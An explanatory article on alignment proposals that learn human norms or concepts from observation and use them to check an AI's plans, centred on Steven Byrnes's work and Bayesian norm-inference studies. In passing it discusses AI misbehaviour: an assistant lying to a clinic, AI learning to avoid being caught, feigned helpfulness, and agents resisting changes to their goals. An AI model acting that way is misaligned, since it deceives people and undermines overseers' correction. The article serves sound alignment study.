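# Learning human norms by observation and using them to check an AI system's plans

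## What does it mean to check plans against a learned human concept?

Checking plans against a learned human concept is a proposed way to keep an artificial intelligence (AI) system's behaviour acceptable to people. The system learns from recordings of human life, such as video and text, what people mean by an idea like "following the norms" or "being helpful". Before it acts, it scores the plans it is considering by how well they fit that idea and drops those that fit badly. The proposal belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has published versions of it since 2021. Related ideas are older. In 2001, Bill Hibbard proposed that machines learn to recognise human happiness and take it as their basic value. Byrnes wrote his design for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system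 able to do most intellectual work that people can do, and in particular for a brain-like kind that nobody has built. The complete design remains a proposal, although researchers have tried out some of its parts on existing systems.

Suppose a woman asks a software assistant to get her a dental appointment this week. The clinic's calendar is full, apart from two slots a day that it reserves for emergencies. The assistant plans to call the clinic and falsely report severe pain to get one of those slots. The plan would get her the appointment she asked for, but it breaks the norm against lying to get ahead of people who are in pain, which she would have thought too obvious to mention.

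The plan's steps look harmless, since they are only a phone call, a description of symptoms and a booking. To catch the fault, a check needs facts that are in neither the request nor the calendar. The woman has no pain, so the description is false. The receptionist will believe it, and somebody with an abscess may not get an appointment. The check also has to allow plans that are merely clever, such as ringing at eight in the morning when the cancellations come in. A written ban on inventing symptoms would not solve the problem, because the planner could invent a referral instead. Byrnes hopes that a learned concept would work more like a list of permitted conduct than a list of offences, because it measures how closely a plan resembles what an ethical person would plausibly do. He doubts that this would be enough by itself.

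A *norm* is a rule about what one should or should not do that a group shares and expects its members to follow. A *normative concept* is any concept that sorts conduct into better and worse, such as honesty, helpfulness or norm-following. The AI system's *world model* predicts what will happen, including the effects of an action. Here it predicts that the receptionist will give up the slot. The *planner* proposes courses of action and compares them. The *value function* is a learned estimate of how good a situation, thought or plan is overall, and the planner uses it to rank options. A *concept detector* is a trained component that outputs how strongly a situation, thought or plan fits only one concept, say 0.9 for "someone is deceiving someone". Byrnes calls it a "thought assessor" and treats a set of them as the components of a multidimensional value function.

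A *plan check* scores a candidate plan with one or more detectors before the system carries it out. It is a *self-check* when the judging system is the planner itself or shares the planner's model. Byrnes's design is a self-check because his detectors read the planner's own world model. If that model wrongly predicts that the emergency slot would have gone unused, both the planner and the check will be wrong.

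### From recordings to a verdict on a plan

The system first takes in a great deal of video and text and adjusts its world model to better predict what comes next. Nobody labels the data, and the resulting model has no labels either. Byrnes imagined in 2021 that a programmer who opened it would find a long list of entries, such as one linking number 98739 to number 24567982, which tends to follow it. The programmer would also find a value function that gives number 5892748 a value of +3.52 in the context of number 83246. If the data were rich enough, some group of these entries becomes active when people deceive each other, because the system must distinguish a lie from a mistake to predict well what the liar does next.

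The designers then have to identify that group. One way is to show the system the word "deception", which activates a few thousand entries, and then a video in which Alice deceives Bob, which activates tens of thousands. The entries active both times may be the concept they want. Byrnes had no strong argument for or against this working. In *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2026) he warns against relying on it too heavily. Careful scrutiny might identify one entry, but there would be millions, they would keep changing as the system learned, and a developer who kept pausing the system to check them again would fall behind a less careful competitor.

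The other route is to train a detector. People mark, second by second, where a video shows deception, and the training procedure uses those marks to correct the detector's output. Byrnes thinks the two routes are more alike than they seem, since people learn words such as "helpful" largely from examples. In his 2022 version, the designers freeze the detectors before the system starts operating, though he suspects the system might have to return to the labelled videos occasionally so that the detectors keep up with its growing world model.

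When the planner proposes ringing the clinic with a false story, the world model predicts what would follow, and the detectors respond to the whole imagined episode. The deception detector should respond as it did to Alice and Bob, even though the system itself is now the liar. Whether it would is an open difficulty that Byrnes calls the first-person problem. The check happens before the call, whereas a system that learned only from blame would have to tell the lie and get caught before it could learn.

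A plan that scores well goes ahead. If the false story scores badly, the planner drops it and looks for another option, such as the cancellation list. In Byrnes's 2021 sketch, the system also treats plans as unappealing when the detectors disagree or give no clear reading, and it keeps searching. If it finds no acceptable plan, it either does nothing, which the designers have fixed in advance as always permissible, or pauses and asks a person for guidance.

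### Byrnes's versions, 2021 to 2026

Byrnes arrived at this design partly by ruling out others. In a 2021 survey post on controlling AGI, he considered which human motives for helping might lead a machine to help its supervisor. People sometimes help because praise feels good and blame feels bad, but a machine with that motive could still deceive its supervisor whenever it could escape blame. People also help because they enjoy seeing others happy, but a machine with that motive would deceive its supervisor whenever the deception left him happier. And some people like to think of themselves as helpful and dislike to think of themselves as manipulative. In the dental case, the receptionist never finds out and the patient is delighted, so a machine that sought praise or the patient's happiness would make the call. Only an aversion to deception itself would stop it, and labelled examples seem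 able to instil that aversion.

In 2022 Byrnes worked this out in more detail under the name "Controlled AGI", as part of a long series on brain-like AI. In this version, many detectors run at once, some for safety and some for the task. He imagines, for instance, a system that can think only thoughts that fit both "I am being helpful" and "there will be less global warming". He last revised the text in January 2026, and its wording is now slightly more cautious. In July 2024 he was "pretty optimistic" that designers could get an AGI to value an abstract concept, and he now finds it "pretty plausible".

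*Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like AGI* (2023) proposes a version of the idea with a single intervention. Once the system has learned the concept "human flourishing" from human language, the designers find the activity in its network that corresponds to the phrase. They then edit the value function to assign a very high value to that activity and, perhaps, zero to everything else.

Byrnes explains the intervention with a story about the moon. Imagine that the person you admire most in the world tells you that the moon is wonderful, and that the remark changes you completely. You gaze at the moon more often. You might collect moon-themed trading cards or volunteer for a lunar mission, and you would certainly oppose a villain who planned to blow the moon up. Nobody taught you any of these attitudes one by one. On Byrnes's account, a thought is made of pieces, and its value is roughly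 a weighted average of theirs:

value of thought = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

where each v is the value of a piece and each w is the attention that piece gets. The thought of a moon poster contains "the moon", "a poster on a wall" and "a white circle on a black background". Raise the value of the moon and you raise the value of the poster, the trading card and the space mission with it. (The villain's plot comes out negative, Byrnes suggests, because it is a thought in two steps, with the moon there and then gone, and what registers is the drop. He is unsure of the details.)

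He concedes that valuing "the moon" hardly makes sense, because the moon is neither an action nor a state of the world, the kinds of things that can be good. But people do value bare concepts, and he expects that a brain-like AGI could too. If it valued human flourishing the way the convert values the moon, it would, with luck, look for plans that include flourishing and reject plans that end it.

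Byrnes claims only that this plan might work with luck. He wrote in 2023 that he wanted a plan with a strong reason to expect success and that this was not one. He would suggest it if somebody published the algorithm for a dangerous brain-like AGI tomorrow, but he could not say whether it would lead to a good future. He was no happier with it at the end of 2025. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he judges that both this plan and its main rival, which would build something like human social instincts into the machine, have "severe issues, which might or might not be solvable at all". His chief complaint about the concept plan is that the designers plant a desire at one moment, but the system goes on learning, so they have to hope that the desire still leads to good outcomes after the system has acquired new ideas and options. It also unnerves him that no agent with motives of this kind has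 ever existed.

### The kind of system the argument assumes

All of these versions assume model-based reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error from a reward, which is a score computed by a rule its programmers wrote. A model-based system also learns a world model, which it uses to predict the results of actions before taking them. Byrnes thinks the human brain runs some undiscovered variety of this algorithm, that somebody will eventually work it out, and that AGI will follow.

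The proposal depends closely on that architecture. Designers can raise the value of one concept only if they can edit the value function without changing the world model. They can score plans before the system acts only if the planner lays out candidates in a form the detectors can process.

Language models, the text-predicting networks behind today's chatbots, do not divide up so neatly, and Byrnes thinks his plan is probably irrelevant to very different routes to AGI. He also argues that well-behaved chatbots don't show that the problem is solved. A chatbot asked to rid a file of memory leaks will rarely do so by deleting all the code. *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* attributes this to the fact that language models learn overwhelmingly by imitating what people have written. A planner trained by reinforcement learning finds its own solutions, which need not resemble what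 a person would have done. Byrnes concludes that one cannot extrapolate from one kind of system to the other.

He may distinguish too sharply between language models and the other kind of system. Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning, on tasks such as coding where a program can grade the result, and the more of a model's skill comes from that training, the less his point about imitation applies to it. He acknowledges that his reason for concentrating on the other kind of system is partly a guess that language models will level off before they reach AGI. At the end of 2025, he admitted that they had not yet leveled off.

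The early steps of the plan check carry over to language models better than the later ones. A language model learns normative concepts from text without anybody building a detector. One reader, replying to Byrnes beneath *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like AGI*, suggested that text alone might be enough to learn an idea as abstract as human flourishing, and that reinforcement-learning systems built out of language models could make good use of his plan because they have so much data. A language-model agent, which is a language model with tools that let it act, can also write out several plans, and a second model can score them before the agent acts. But such a network has no obvious place to set "human flourishing" to a high number. A written plan may also leave out part of what the agent goes on to do, whereas Byrnes's detectors would read the thought itself.

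### A goal to maximise or a test to pass

A system can use a learned concept as a goal or as a test. Let C(p) be the detector's score for how well a plan p fits the concept, and let U(p) be how well p does the task at hand. If the concept is a goal, the system picks the plan with the largest C(p). If the concept is a test, the system discards every plan whose C(p) falls below some threshold and picks the plan with the largest U(p) from the rest.

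Some invented scores for the dental appointment show how far apart the two can be.

| Plan | U: chance of an appointment this week | C: fit with "following the norms" |
|---|---|---|
| Report pain that isn't there | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Ring at eight for a cancellation | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Take the next ordinary slot, in three weeks | 0.00 | 0.98 |

A system with no check makes the false report. A system that tests its plans against a threshold of 0.8 calls at eight. A system that tries to follow the norms as perfectly as possible books the slot in three weeks' time, and the woman still has her ineffectual complaint about assistants.

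Using the concept as a goal goes wrong at the concept's extremes. Byrnes himself worries that no possible future perfectly matches "human flourishing", so a very capable system pursuing the best available match might stop human society from ever changing, or replace people with an endless computer game about people. Using the concept as a test gives the system no reason to seek such extremes, but a planner that strongly favours the false report still has a reason to keep rewording it until some version scores 0.81. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once somebody optimises it. The system also needs U to supply a purpose, because the test gives it no basis for choosing among the plans that pass.

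The 2023 plan uses its concept purely as a goal. "Controlled AGI" leans towards using concepts as tests. Byrnes advises against simply adding up the detectors' scores, because a very high score on one could then make up for a disastrous score on honesty, and he considers minimum thresholds instead. Yet he also wonders whether "I am being helpful" might be sufficient as the goal, with no separate task, because a system bent on helping someone who wants to reduce global warming would come up with plans for reducing it. Norm-following could hardly serve as the goal in this way, because it leaves open what to do within the norms. For example, someone who follows the norms by ringing the clinic at eight still needs a reason to ring, such as a bad tooth.

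## Which concept should the plans be checked against?

Suppose the woman now has her dentist appointment at nine on Thursday. She is always late, so the assistant considers telling her it is at half past eight. An honesty detector should reject that plan because it contains a lie. A detector for human flourishing would probably accept it, since she would arrive on time and nobody would be worse off. Whether the plan is helpful depends on how she would react if she found out. Whether it breaks a norm depends on who is speaking, because the lie might be acceptable from a sister but would not be from a receptionist.

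| Concept | What passes | What fails | Where examples come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following norms | Anything the group tolerates, including useless plans and some white lies | Breaches of the group's rules, written or not | Ordinary life, where people mostly keep to norms and tell off those who don't |
| Being helpful | Whatever serves the person's aims, perhaps at a stranger's expense | Obstruction, manipulation, obeying only the letter of a request | Scenes of people helping, though a show of helpfulness looks the same |
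| Being honest | Any harm done openly | Lies and misleading hints | Scenes in which the viewer knows what a character doesn't |
| Promoting human flourishing | Anything that leaves people better off, deception included | Plans that leave people worse off, however politely | Scenes of people thriving, and uses of the phrase itself |

Honesty is the narrowest of the four concepts. An assistant that threatened the receptionist with a bad review every hour until she found a slot would still be honest. Byrnes wants a detector for deception anyway, because deceiving people is useful for almost any goal and a planner is likely to consider it. His six safety detectors check whether a plan is helpful, honest and norm-following, whether anyone gets hurt, whether the plan has a low impact, and whether the system would be tampering with its own code or motives. Norm-following is the catch-all, meant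 to stop strange solutions that nobody foresaw. He grants that helpfulness might make the rest unnecessary, but he would keep them as extra protection. Designers can therefore use several concepts at once, but they need a way to combine the scores.

### Three motives for helping

"Being helpful" can describe any of the three motives that Byrnes distinguished in 2021: wanting approval, sharing other people's happiness, and liking to be helpful for its own sake. The helper's motive affects which lies they would tell.

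A helper who wants approval avoids only the lies that somebody might discover. Byrnes expects an AI to have roughly this motive if a programmer simply wires a reward button to it. Supervisors could do better by rewarding the AI only when it does the right thing for the right reason, but Byrnes knows of no reliable way to see its reasons.

A helper who shares other people's happiness avoids only the lies that would upset them, and so might well tell the lie about half past eight. Byrnes also doesn't know how to install this motive reliably. It might take something like the human capacity for empathy. He thinks people can avoid empathizing by reasoning about others coldly, as they would about any other problem, and a machine might do the same.

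Byrnes thinks only a dislike of deception itself could rule out deception that is never caught, because of how the machine would learn it. Someone labelling a film can see a lie that no character discovers, and can mark it as bad even if the victim ends up better off. The label doesn't depend on discovery or anyone's feelings, so the concept the machine learns from it need not either.

Even so, this motive might not rule out such deception. If labels on other people's lies fail to give the machine an aversion to its own, the designers will have to let it act and label its actions. They can label only the lies they notice, so the machine might learn to avoid getting caught, which would again leave the designers with a machine that seeks approval.

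The motives aren't so separate in people either. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes two ways someone might come to take pride in an encyclopedic knowledge of Disney princesses. She may love the films, or the cool older kids at school may be into them. If the second route is common, many people who like to think of themselves as helpful came to do so because they wanted somebody's approval. A machine that learned the concept from labelled video wouldn't have that history, and nobody knows how much that matters.

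### Why flourishing was the example

In his 2023 plan, Byrnes nevertheless used "human flourishing" as his example instead of "I am being helpful", mainly because it is easier to locate in a machine's network. To find the activity that corresponds to the machine's own sincere helpfulness, the designers would have to observe it while it was being sincerely helpful, but a machine that was only pretending until it could act otherwise would behave the same way. To find the activity for flourishing, they could see what becomes active when a character in a video says "human flourishing". Byrnes was also slightly sceptical that a docile helper is the right thing to build.

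Byrnes had a different objection to coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. It means, roughly, what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had matured further together. Byrnes said that the most similar things in his own mind were philosophical blog posts and thought experiments, and that he would have no idea whether a described future matched the concept. A detector judges by resemblance to examples, so it could do little with a concept whose instances nobody can recognise. For a similar reason, he rejected a reader's suggestion that the machine should increase the total subjective utility of all sentient beings, weighted by how conscious they are. He thought this was a chain of several thoughts, whereas his plan needs a single concept.

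All of this concerns how easily designers could identify a concept in the machine. It doesn't show that flourishing would be a good concept to check plans against, and Byrnes regards the best target as an open question.

### Norms or values

Extrapolated volition also assumes that people's wishes would converge. Yudkowsky illustrated this with religious fundamentalists who are about to finish the first superintelligent AI and imagine that an atheist had got there first. Both sides eventually accept each other's arguments and agree not to impose their morality. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, think the story treats moral disagreement as a kind of misunderstanding. They argue that people in a working society will always disagree about fundamental things. People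 live together because they have ways of settling conflicts, including laws, courts and shared norms. An AI system that fits into those arrangements doesn't need to find an underlying goal that everyone shares.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a more practical case for norms in 2019. He divided learning human values into learning what to do and learning what not to do. He argued that ordinary AI research will keep making progress on what to do, and that catastrophes happen when a system doesn't know what to avoid. If systems avoid the worst mistakes, people stay in charge and can take as long as they like to work out what they value. Shah also thought that norms might be easier to learn than values. People hardly know their own values, but children learn not to litter, and researchers can already test whether a machine has learned such norms. He claimed that following norms is easier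 than learning human values in full, but he did not claim that it is easier than building a system that accepts correction.

Norms also record agreements that people have already reached. One of Shah's readers pointed out that a careful driver may not mind whether everyone keeps to the left or to the right, but she needs everyone to do the same. A machine that learns the local rule doesn't have to derive it from each driver's preferences.

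It is also hard to learn everything that matters about conduct from behaviour alone. In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz criticise learning values by inferring people's aims from what they do, and argue that moral judgement also depends on time and on what might have happened instead. For example, a woman who stays at home this evening has done nothing wrong unless she promised last week to be somewhere else.

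In *Alignment is social*, Gillian Hadfield (2025) objects to developers' usual practice of collecting people's preferences or writing down principles, then training a model on the result. She thinks this misdescribes people, because what they find acceptable depends on institutions. For her, these include courts and legislatures, but also an office conversation about who left the milk out. Their judgments change, as they did about masks during the COVID pandemic. She therefore wants machines to have "normative competence", the ability to enter an unfamiliar community and work out what its members will accept and what they will punish. Her example of a model without it is an image model that had learned that it is bad to draw only white men and applied this rule to German soldiers in 1943. She thinks a human illustrator would have asked whether the client was a history professor or Lin-Manuel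 Miranda, whose musical *Hamilton* casts non-white actors as America's founders.

A listener suggested to Hadfield that each person carries a model of these institutions in her head, which developers could extract. Hadfield agreed, but said that a machine would still have to keep watching, because the institutions and the behaviour around them keep changing. This is a problem for Byrnes's 2022 design, in which the designers freeze the detectors before the system starts work. A detector for norm-following would start to go out of date as soon as it was frozen, though one for deception might work for years.

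Leibo and colleagues are optimistic that machines can learn norms. In 2016, AI safety researchers worried about how to get a cleaning robot to throw away stray sweet wrappers but put aside stray mobile phones. A language model can already identify which of the two probably belongs to somebody, and one can tell it to behave as a human janitor would. But a planner that has learned a norm can still break it. The optimism also rests partly on the claim that today's most powerful systems learned by imitating people and not by reinforcement learning. That claim was truer in 2024 than it is now.

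### Where norms fall short

Norms differ between groups, and a joke that suits a comedy writer's assistant would be out of place in a kindergarten. Leibo and colleagues therefore propose that developers build many systems, each adapted to its users' community. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, a follow-up by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), criticizes most approaches to making AI behave acceptably as one-size-fits-all. Adapting a system to one community works for a chatbot with a settled audience, but it works less well for an assistant that telephones a clinic on a patient's behalf, because the call may involve two communities with different norms. Somebody then has to decide whose norms govern the call, and a detector trained on either community would apply that community's norms by default.

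A worse difficulty is that a norm can be unjust, as Leibo and colleagues concede. They note that people in many societies once regarded slavery as appropriate, and they cite research showing that women still take on more than their share of thankless tasks at work. They define a norm as behaviour that a widespread pattern of approval and disapproval encourages, and neither their definition nor Hadfield's requires the behaviour to be good. When a listener asked whether AI agents should be allowed to change norms, Hadfield answered that she was speaking as a behavioural scientist and that groups would have to decide this through their institutions.

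Defenders of norms can best reply, as Shah does, that people stay in charge and can reform their own rules, so a norm-following machine need be no worse than the people around it. But reform often begins with people who break a norm and persuade others to join them, and millions of assistants that never break one would considerably strengthen existing norms.

Norms also conflict. One of Shah's readers imagined a robot that will not enter a burning flat to rescue the occupant because nobody has invited it in. Shah answered that written rules are only a starting point and that a machine must infer the real norms from what people do and say. That seems right, since nobody blames a neighbour for breaking down the door in a fire. Shah's answer also makes norms harder to distinguish from values. A machine that knows when to break down the door has understood the purpose of the rule about private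 property, and another critic of norm-based approaches has argued that learning the spirit of a law takes much the same work as learning human values.

The most serious objection is that human norms may not guard against abilities that no human has had. Suppose a society lets people say whatever they like and encourages them to be interesting. This is harmless among humans because there is a limit to how interesting a person can be. But a far more capable machine might find a sequence of words that takes over the listener's mind, without breaking any rule. Shah accepted the problem. He thought that if the norms never change, a capable system will very likely find a harmful plan they don't forbid, but that the approach might be fine if they change as fast as the world does. Institutions have often adapted to new inventions, but usually after the inventions have harmed someone. Norms are therefore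 a better guide for an assistant doing a job that people already do than for a machine with new abilities.

### Conduct or outcomes

Honesty, helpfulness and norm-following describe how the system itself behaves, while flourishing describes how things turn out for people, whoever brings it about. Byrnes thinks the difference matters a great deal for safety. He would congratulate someone whose AGI disliked being deceptive itself, but if it disliked people being deceptive, he would urge them to shut it off before it escaped and killed everyone. An AGI that wants less lying in the world has a reason to watch people, restrain them or get rid of them, whereas one that objects only to its own lies can avoid them by saying nothing.

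He therefore wants early AGIs to treat a bad event they caused as much worse than one they had nothing to do with. He expects such a machine to be cautious and do nothing when in doubt. He also thinks people's sense of responsibility is fairly hard to fool. For example, someone who builds a robot that robs a bank can't persuade anyone, including herself, that only the robot did wrong.

Motives about conduct may also be easier to correct. In a discussion beneath his 2023 plan, Byrnes argued that an agent with desires about the distant future will resist changes to those desires, because once changed it would no longer bring about that future. An agent that wants to be virtuous would not necessarily resist this way.

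An assistant that judged only its own conduct would be somewhat indifferent to problems it didn't cause. It might notice that the clinic had double-booked a patient with an abscess and say nothing. Doing nothing can also cause harm, as one of Shah's readers observed, since a robot that stands still in a doorway traps whoever is behind it. The distinction between the system's own conduct and other people's is also easy to lose. "I would be allowing a deception" is grammatically about the system's own conduct, but a machine determined never to allow one would have to police everybody.

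So the concept Byrnes finds easiest to point to is of a kind he considers less safe. For a check that only rejects plans, conduct concepts still seem better. Norm-following is the broadest of these, but honesty should have its own detector because norms tolerate some lies. Flourishing would be a poor substitute for either, since it would pass any deception that the system expected to turn out well.

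A system whose plans are checked against a conduct concept still pursues outcomes, however. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* raises the possibility that honesty and helpfulness in people depend on a balance of power, which would not exist between people and a superintelligent machine. Byrnes also worries that desires about outcomes will eventually override desires about conduct in any system that has both, and he thinks a system needs both. The dental assistant has both from the start, since its planner pursues the appointment and only the check rejects the lie.

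## How can a norm be inferred from what people do?

Nearly everyone in a dentist's waiting room looks at a phone, and nearly everyone waits their turn. Only waiting your turn is a norm, because others would object if someone jumped the queue, while nobody thinks patients ought to look at their phones. A video of the room would show both only as things patients regularly do. A system that checks plans against norms has to distinguish them, or it may flag reading a newspaper instead of a phone as strongly as jumping the queue.

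Social scientists call a regularity in behaviour a descriptive norm, and a rule about what people should do an injunctive norm. Checking a plan requires injunctive norms, but recordings mostly show behaviour, because people usually don't voice approval. For example, people rarely thank a patient for waiting his turn, and they have little reason to mention a norm that everyone follows.

Recordings also overrepresent dramatic events, because people choose what to record and what to keep. People film weddings and street fights more often than routine office work, and screenwriters need something to go wrong. A system that learned from crime dramas would greatly overestimate how common murder is. Security camera footage is more representative, but much of it has no sound, so it doesn't capture what people say to someone who has broken a norm.

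### Going round the lawn

Suppose a learner watches people arrive at a lawn that lies between them and wherever they are going. Each of them either walks across it or goes round by the path. The learner wants to know whether there is a norm, N, against walking on the lawn. Bayes' rule gives the odds on N after an observation e:

P(N | e) / P(not N | e) = [P(N) / P(not N)] × [P(e | N) / P(e | not N)]

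The learner multiplies its earlier odds that the norm exists by the ratio of how probable the observation would be if the norm existed to how probable the observation would be if the norm didn't exist.

Suppose the learner starts with a probability of 0.1 (odds of 1 to 9) that the norm "keep off the lawn" exists. In its model, a person walks around the lawn with probability 0.9 if the norm exists and 0.3 if it doesn't, since some people would take the path anyway. If someone does cross, the probability that somebody scolds them is 0.5 with the norm and 0.01 without it.

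| What the learner sees | Probability with the norm | Probability without it | Odds multiply by | New odds | Probability of the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | | | 1 to 9 | 0.10 |
| Five people go round | 0.9 each | 0.3 each | 3⁵ = 243 | 27 to 1 | 0.96 |
| A sixth person crosses | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1/7 | 3.9 to 1 | 0.79 |
| Somebody scolds the sixth person | 0.5 | 0.01 | 50 | 193 to 1 | 0.995 |

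Seeing one person cross removes almost as much support for the norm as seeing two people go round had added. The bystander's scolding more than makes up for this, leaving the learner more confident in the norm than when everybody was going round. If the bystander had said nothing, the odds in favour of the norm would have fallen further after the crossing, to about 1.9 to 1, because under the norm somebody would have objected half the time.

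Now suppose it has been raining and the lawn is muddy, so that people go round with probability 0.9 even if there is no norm. The ratio for each person is then 0.9/0.9, or 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 9 after the first five observations, and seeing more people go round wouldn't change them. A scolding would still be evidence of a norm, unless the scolder was worried about mud on the carpets.

The calculation therefore depends heavily on 0.3, the probability that a person would act this way without the norm. To estimate it, the learner has to know that people like short routes and that the grass is dry. The learner also has to know whether the five people chose independently. If they were a family following the father, they would provide little more evidence than one person.

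Selective filming can also spoil the evidence from scolding. Suppose people post a clip of someone crossing the lawn only when that person gets scolded. Every such clip then contains a scolding whether or not the norm exists, so the scolding multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 1 instead of by 50. To correct for this, the learner would need to know how many people crossed without being scolded and so never appeared online.

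### Whether people reason this way

*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) tested a model of this kind on 200 Americans recruited online. Each participant read two illustrated stories. In one, Casey watches Bailey finish a meal in a restaurant and leave the tray on the table, then either asks Bailey to return it or says nothing. In the other, Darcy watches Avery throw a crumpled piece of paper onto the street, and may or may not ask Avery to pick it up.

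For each story, Tan and Ong randomly divided the participants into five groups. Four groups supplied the numbers that a Bayesian model needs, such as how likely Bailey would be to return the tray if there were a norm and Bailey didn't feel like it. The fifth group, of about fifty people, judged from the characters' actions how likely the norm was and what the characters wanted. Tan and Ong then computed what the fifth group should have concluded and compared this with the group's average answers.

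In both stories, the participants' belief in the norm fell when someone broke it and rose again when the onlooker objected, as in the lawn example. How closely the model's answers matched the participants' depended on how the model connected norms with desires. The figures below are correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Assumption in the model | Tray story | Litter story |
|---|---|---|
| Norms change what people want and also affect their actions directly | 0.944 | 0.934 |
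| Norms affect actions but not desires | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Norms affect actions only by changing desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| There are desires but no norms | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| There are norms but no desires | 0.384 | 0.461 |

Tan and Ong favour the model in the top row. The litter story supports it, but in the tray story it did no better than a model without norms. Averaged over both stories, it scored only slightly higher than the runner-up (0.939 to 0.931). The participants' separate answers about wants and actions support it more clearly. Participants thought that a norm changes what people want and also makes them more likely to comply regardless of what they want.

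The experiment shows fairly well that people combine evidence from an actor and an onlooker roughly according to Bayes' rule. It doesn't show that they can discover an unfamiliar norm this way, since many participants were sure that both norms existed before anyone in the stories acted. Tan and Ong suggest repeating the experiment in a setting where people have no idea what the norms might be. They also set aside how people infer injunctive norms from descriptive ones, which is the main question for a system that learns from silent footage.

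### A learner with 68 candidate norms

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built similar reasoning into software agents. Rule induction means working out a general rule from examples. The agents eat apples in a simulated world with an orchard and a river. The apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby and more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Each agent has its own territory and looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian". An agent that arrives without knowing the norms learns them as follows.

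1. It starts with a list of 68 possible norms, which the researchers generated from a few templates, and gives each a probability of 0.05. A prohibition names an action and a forbidden result, such as moving onto a square that holds an apple and belongs to somebody else. An obligation has a trigger, a required result and a deadline. For example, when more than 30% of the river is dirty, an agent that looks like a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps.
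2. For each possible norm, the learner works out how good each action would be for another agent if that norm were in force. It does this by planning ahead with its world model. An apple is worth 1, an action costs 0.01 and breaking a prohibition costs 1.
3. It turns these values into probabilities by assuming that agents usually choose better actions but sometimes don't. If Q(a) is the value of action a under the norm, the probability of a is proportional to e^Q(a).
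4. It watches what the other agents do and updates the probability of each norm by Bayes' rule.
5. It obeys every norm whose probability has reached 0.95. In some of the experiments, it instead draws a set of norms at random according to their probabilities, obeys those for 10 or 15 steps and then draws again.

The learner also assumes that all the other agents already know and follow the same norms. This may be false, since some of them may be learners too, but it means the learner doesn't have to work out what each of them believes.

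An exact calculation would give a probability to every combination of norms, and 68 norms make about 3 × 10²⁰ combinations. Oldenburg and Tan avoid this by updating the probability of each norm separately, as if it were the only norm in force. When norms overlap, this can lead the learner to accept redundant ones. For example, if the agents keep off the lawn on a Sunday, that supports both "keep off the lawn" and "keep off the lawn on Sundays". A joint calculation could take into account that the general norm already explains the behaviour, but separate updates lead the learner to accept both.

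In the main experiment, a learner watched three experienced agents practise five norms for 300 steps, in each of 13 runs. By the end, it had accepted 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it had accepted were real. Watching for longer led it to find more of the real norms but also to accept more false ones. A quarter of the way through, 47% of the norms it had accepted were real. When the experienced agents practised only one norm, 6% of the norms the learner had accepted by the end were real.

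Some of the false norms were overlapping ones. Others came from the same kind of mistake as in the muddy lawn example. Because the cleaners kept the river fairly clean, the learner never observed anyone moving about while more than 55% of it was dirty, and it inferred that moving at such times was forbidden. It also made the opposite mistake with a real norm, the farmers' duty to pay their cleaner in apples. Farmers had to run after the cleaner to pay and often failed. After 300 steps, the learner still gave this duty a probability of only about 0.4 because it counted the failures as evidence against the duty.

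Oldenburg and Tan stress that their learner needed only hundreds of steps, while earlier systems that learned norms by trial and error from sanctions needed millions. But their learner had a great deal of help, since it knew what the other agents wanted and had a short list of norms that included all the right ones. A plan check that used the learner's conclusions would catch most breaches of the real norms but also reject many harmless plans.

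Two further experiments let agents learn from one another. In one, six agents with limited lifespans taught the norms to their successors just by following them. A ban on picking apples where few were left survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but obligations died out even with lifespans of 600 steps, partly because they came up less often and partly because agents redrew their norms every 10 steps and abandoned duties halfway through. In the other, three beginners with no norms to copy still settled on shared norms, because a mistaken inference can become a real norm when learners imitate other learners. Many of these norms were pointless. One, a rule against moving while facing east, apparently took hold in six of the thirteen runs.

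None of these agents ever punished another. Oldenburg and Tan argue that sanctions are evidence that a norm exists as well as a motive to follow it, but they left testing this to others. Their algorithm therefore has not yet used sanctions, which were the most important evidence in the lawn example.

### Inferring a ban from the routes nobody takes

Robotics researchers have a related method called constraint inference, a form of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches behaviour and tries to infer the reward behind it. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) assumes that the reward is known and looks for whatever else restricts people. Its example is a model of driving that allows speeds of up to 500 km/h, although drivers on one road never exceed 100 km/h because of a speed limit.

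They assume that the probability of a route is proportional to e^R, where R is its total reward, so that shorter routes are more popular. A constraint makes some routes impossible, which leaves more probability for the others. If C is a set of constraints that allows all N observed routes, the probability of observing them is

P(routes | C) = e^(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / Z(C)^N

where Z(C) is the sum of e^R over every route that C still allows. The rewards on top are fixed, so the best explanation is the one that makes Z(C) as small as possible. In other words, the learner looks for the ban that would exclude the most routes that people ought to have liked and never took.

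On the dry lawn, 70% of people would cross if nothing stopped them. A ban raises the probability of going round from 0.3 to 1, so five people going round is about 411 times as probable with a ban as without one. The Bayesian learner multiplied its odds of a ban by only 243, because it allowed for some disobedience. In Scobee and Sastry's method, one person crossing reduces the ban's likelihood to zero, because every demonstrator must respect every constraint. Recordings of ordinary life would violate that requirement within minutes, and Scobee and Sastry name it as something to improve.

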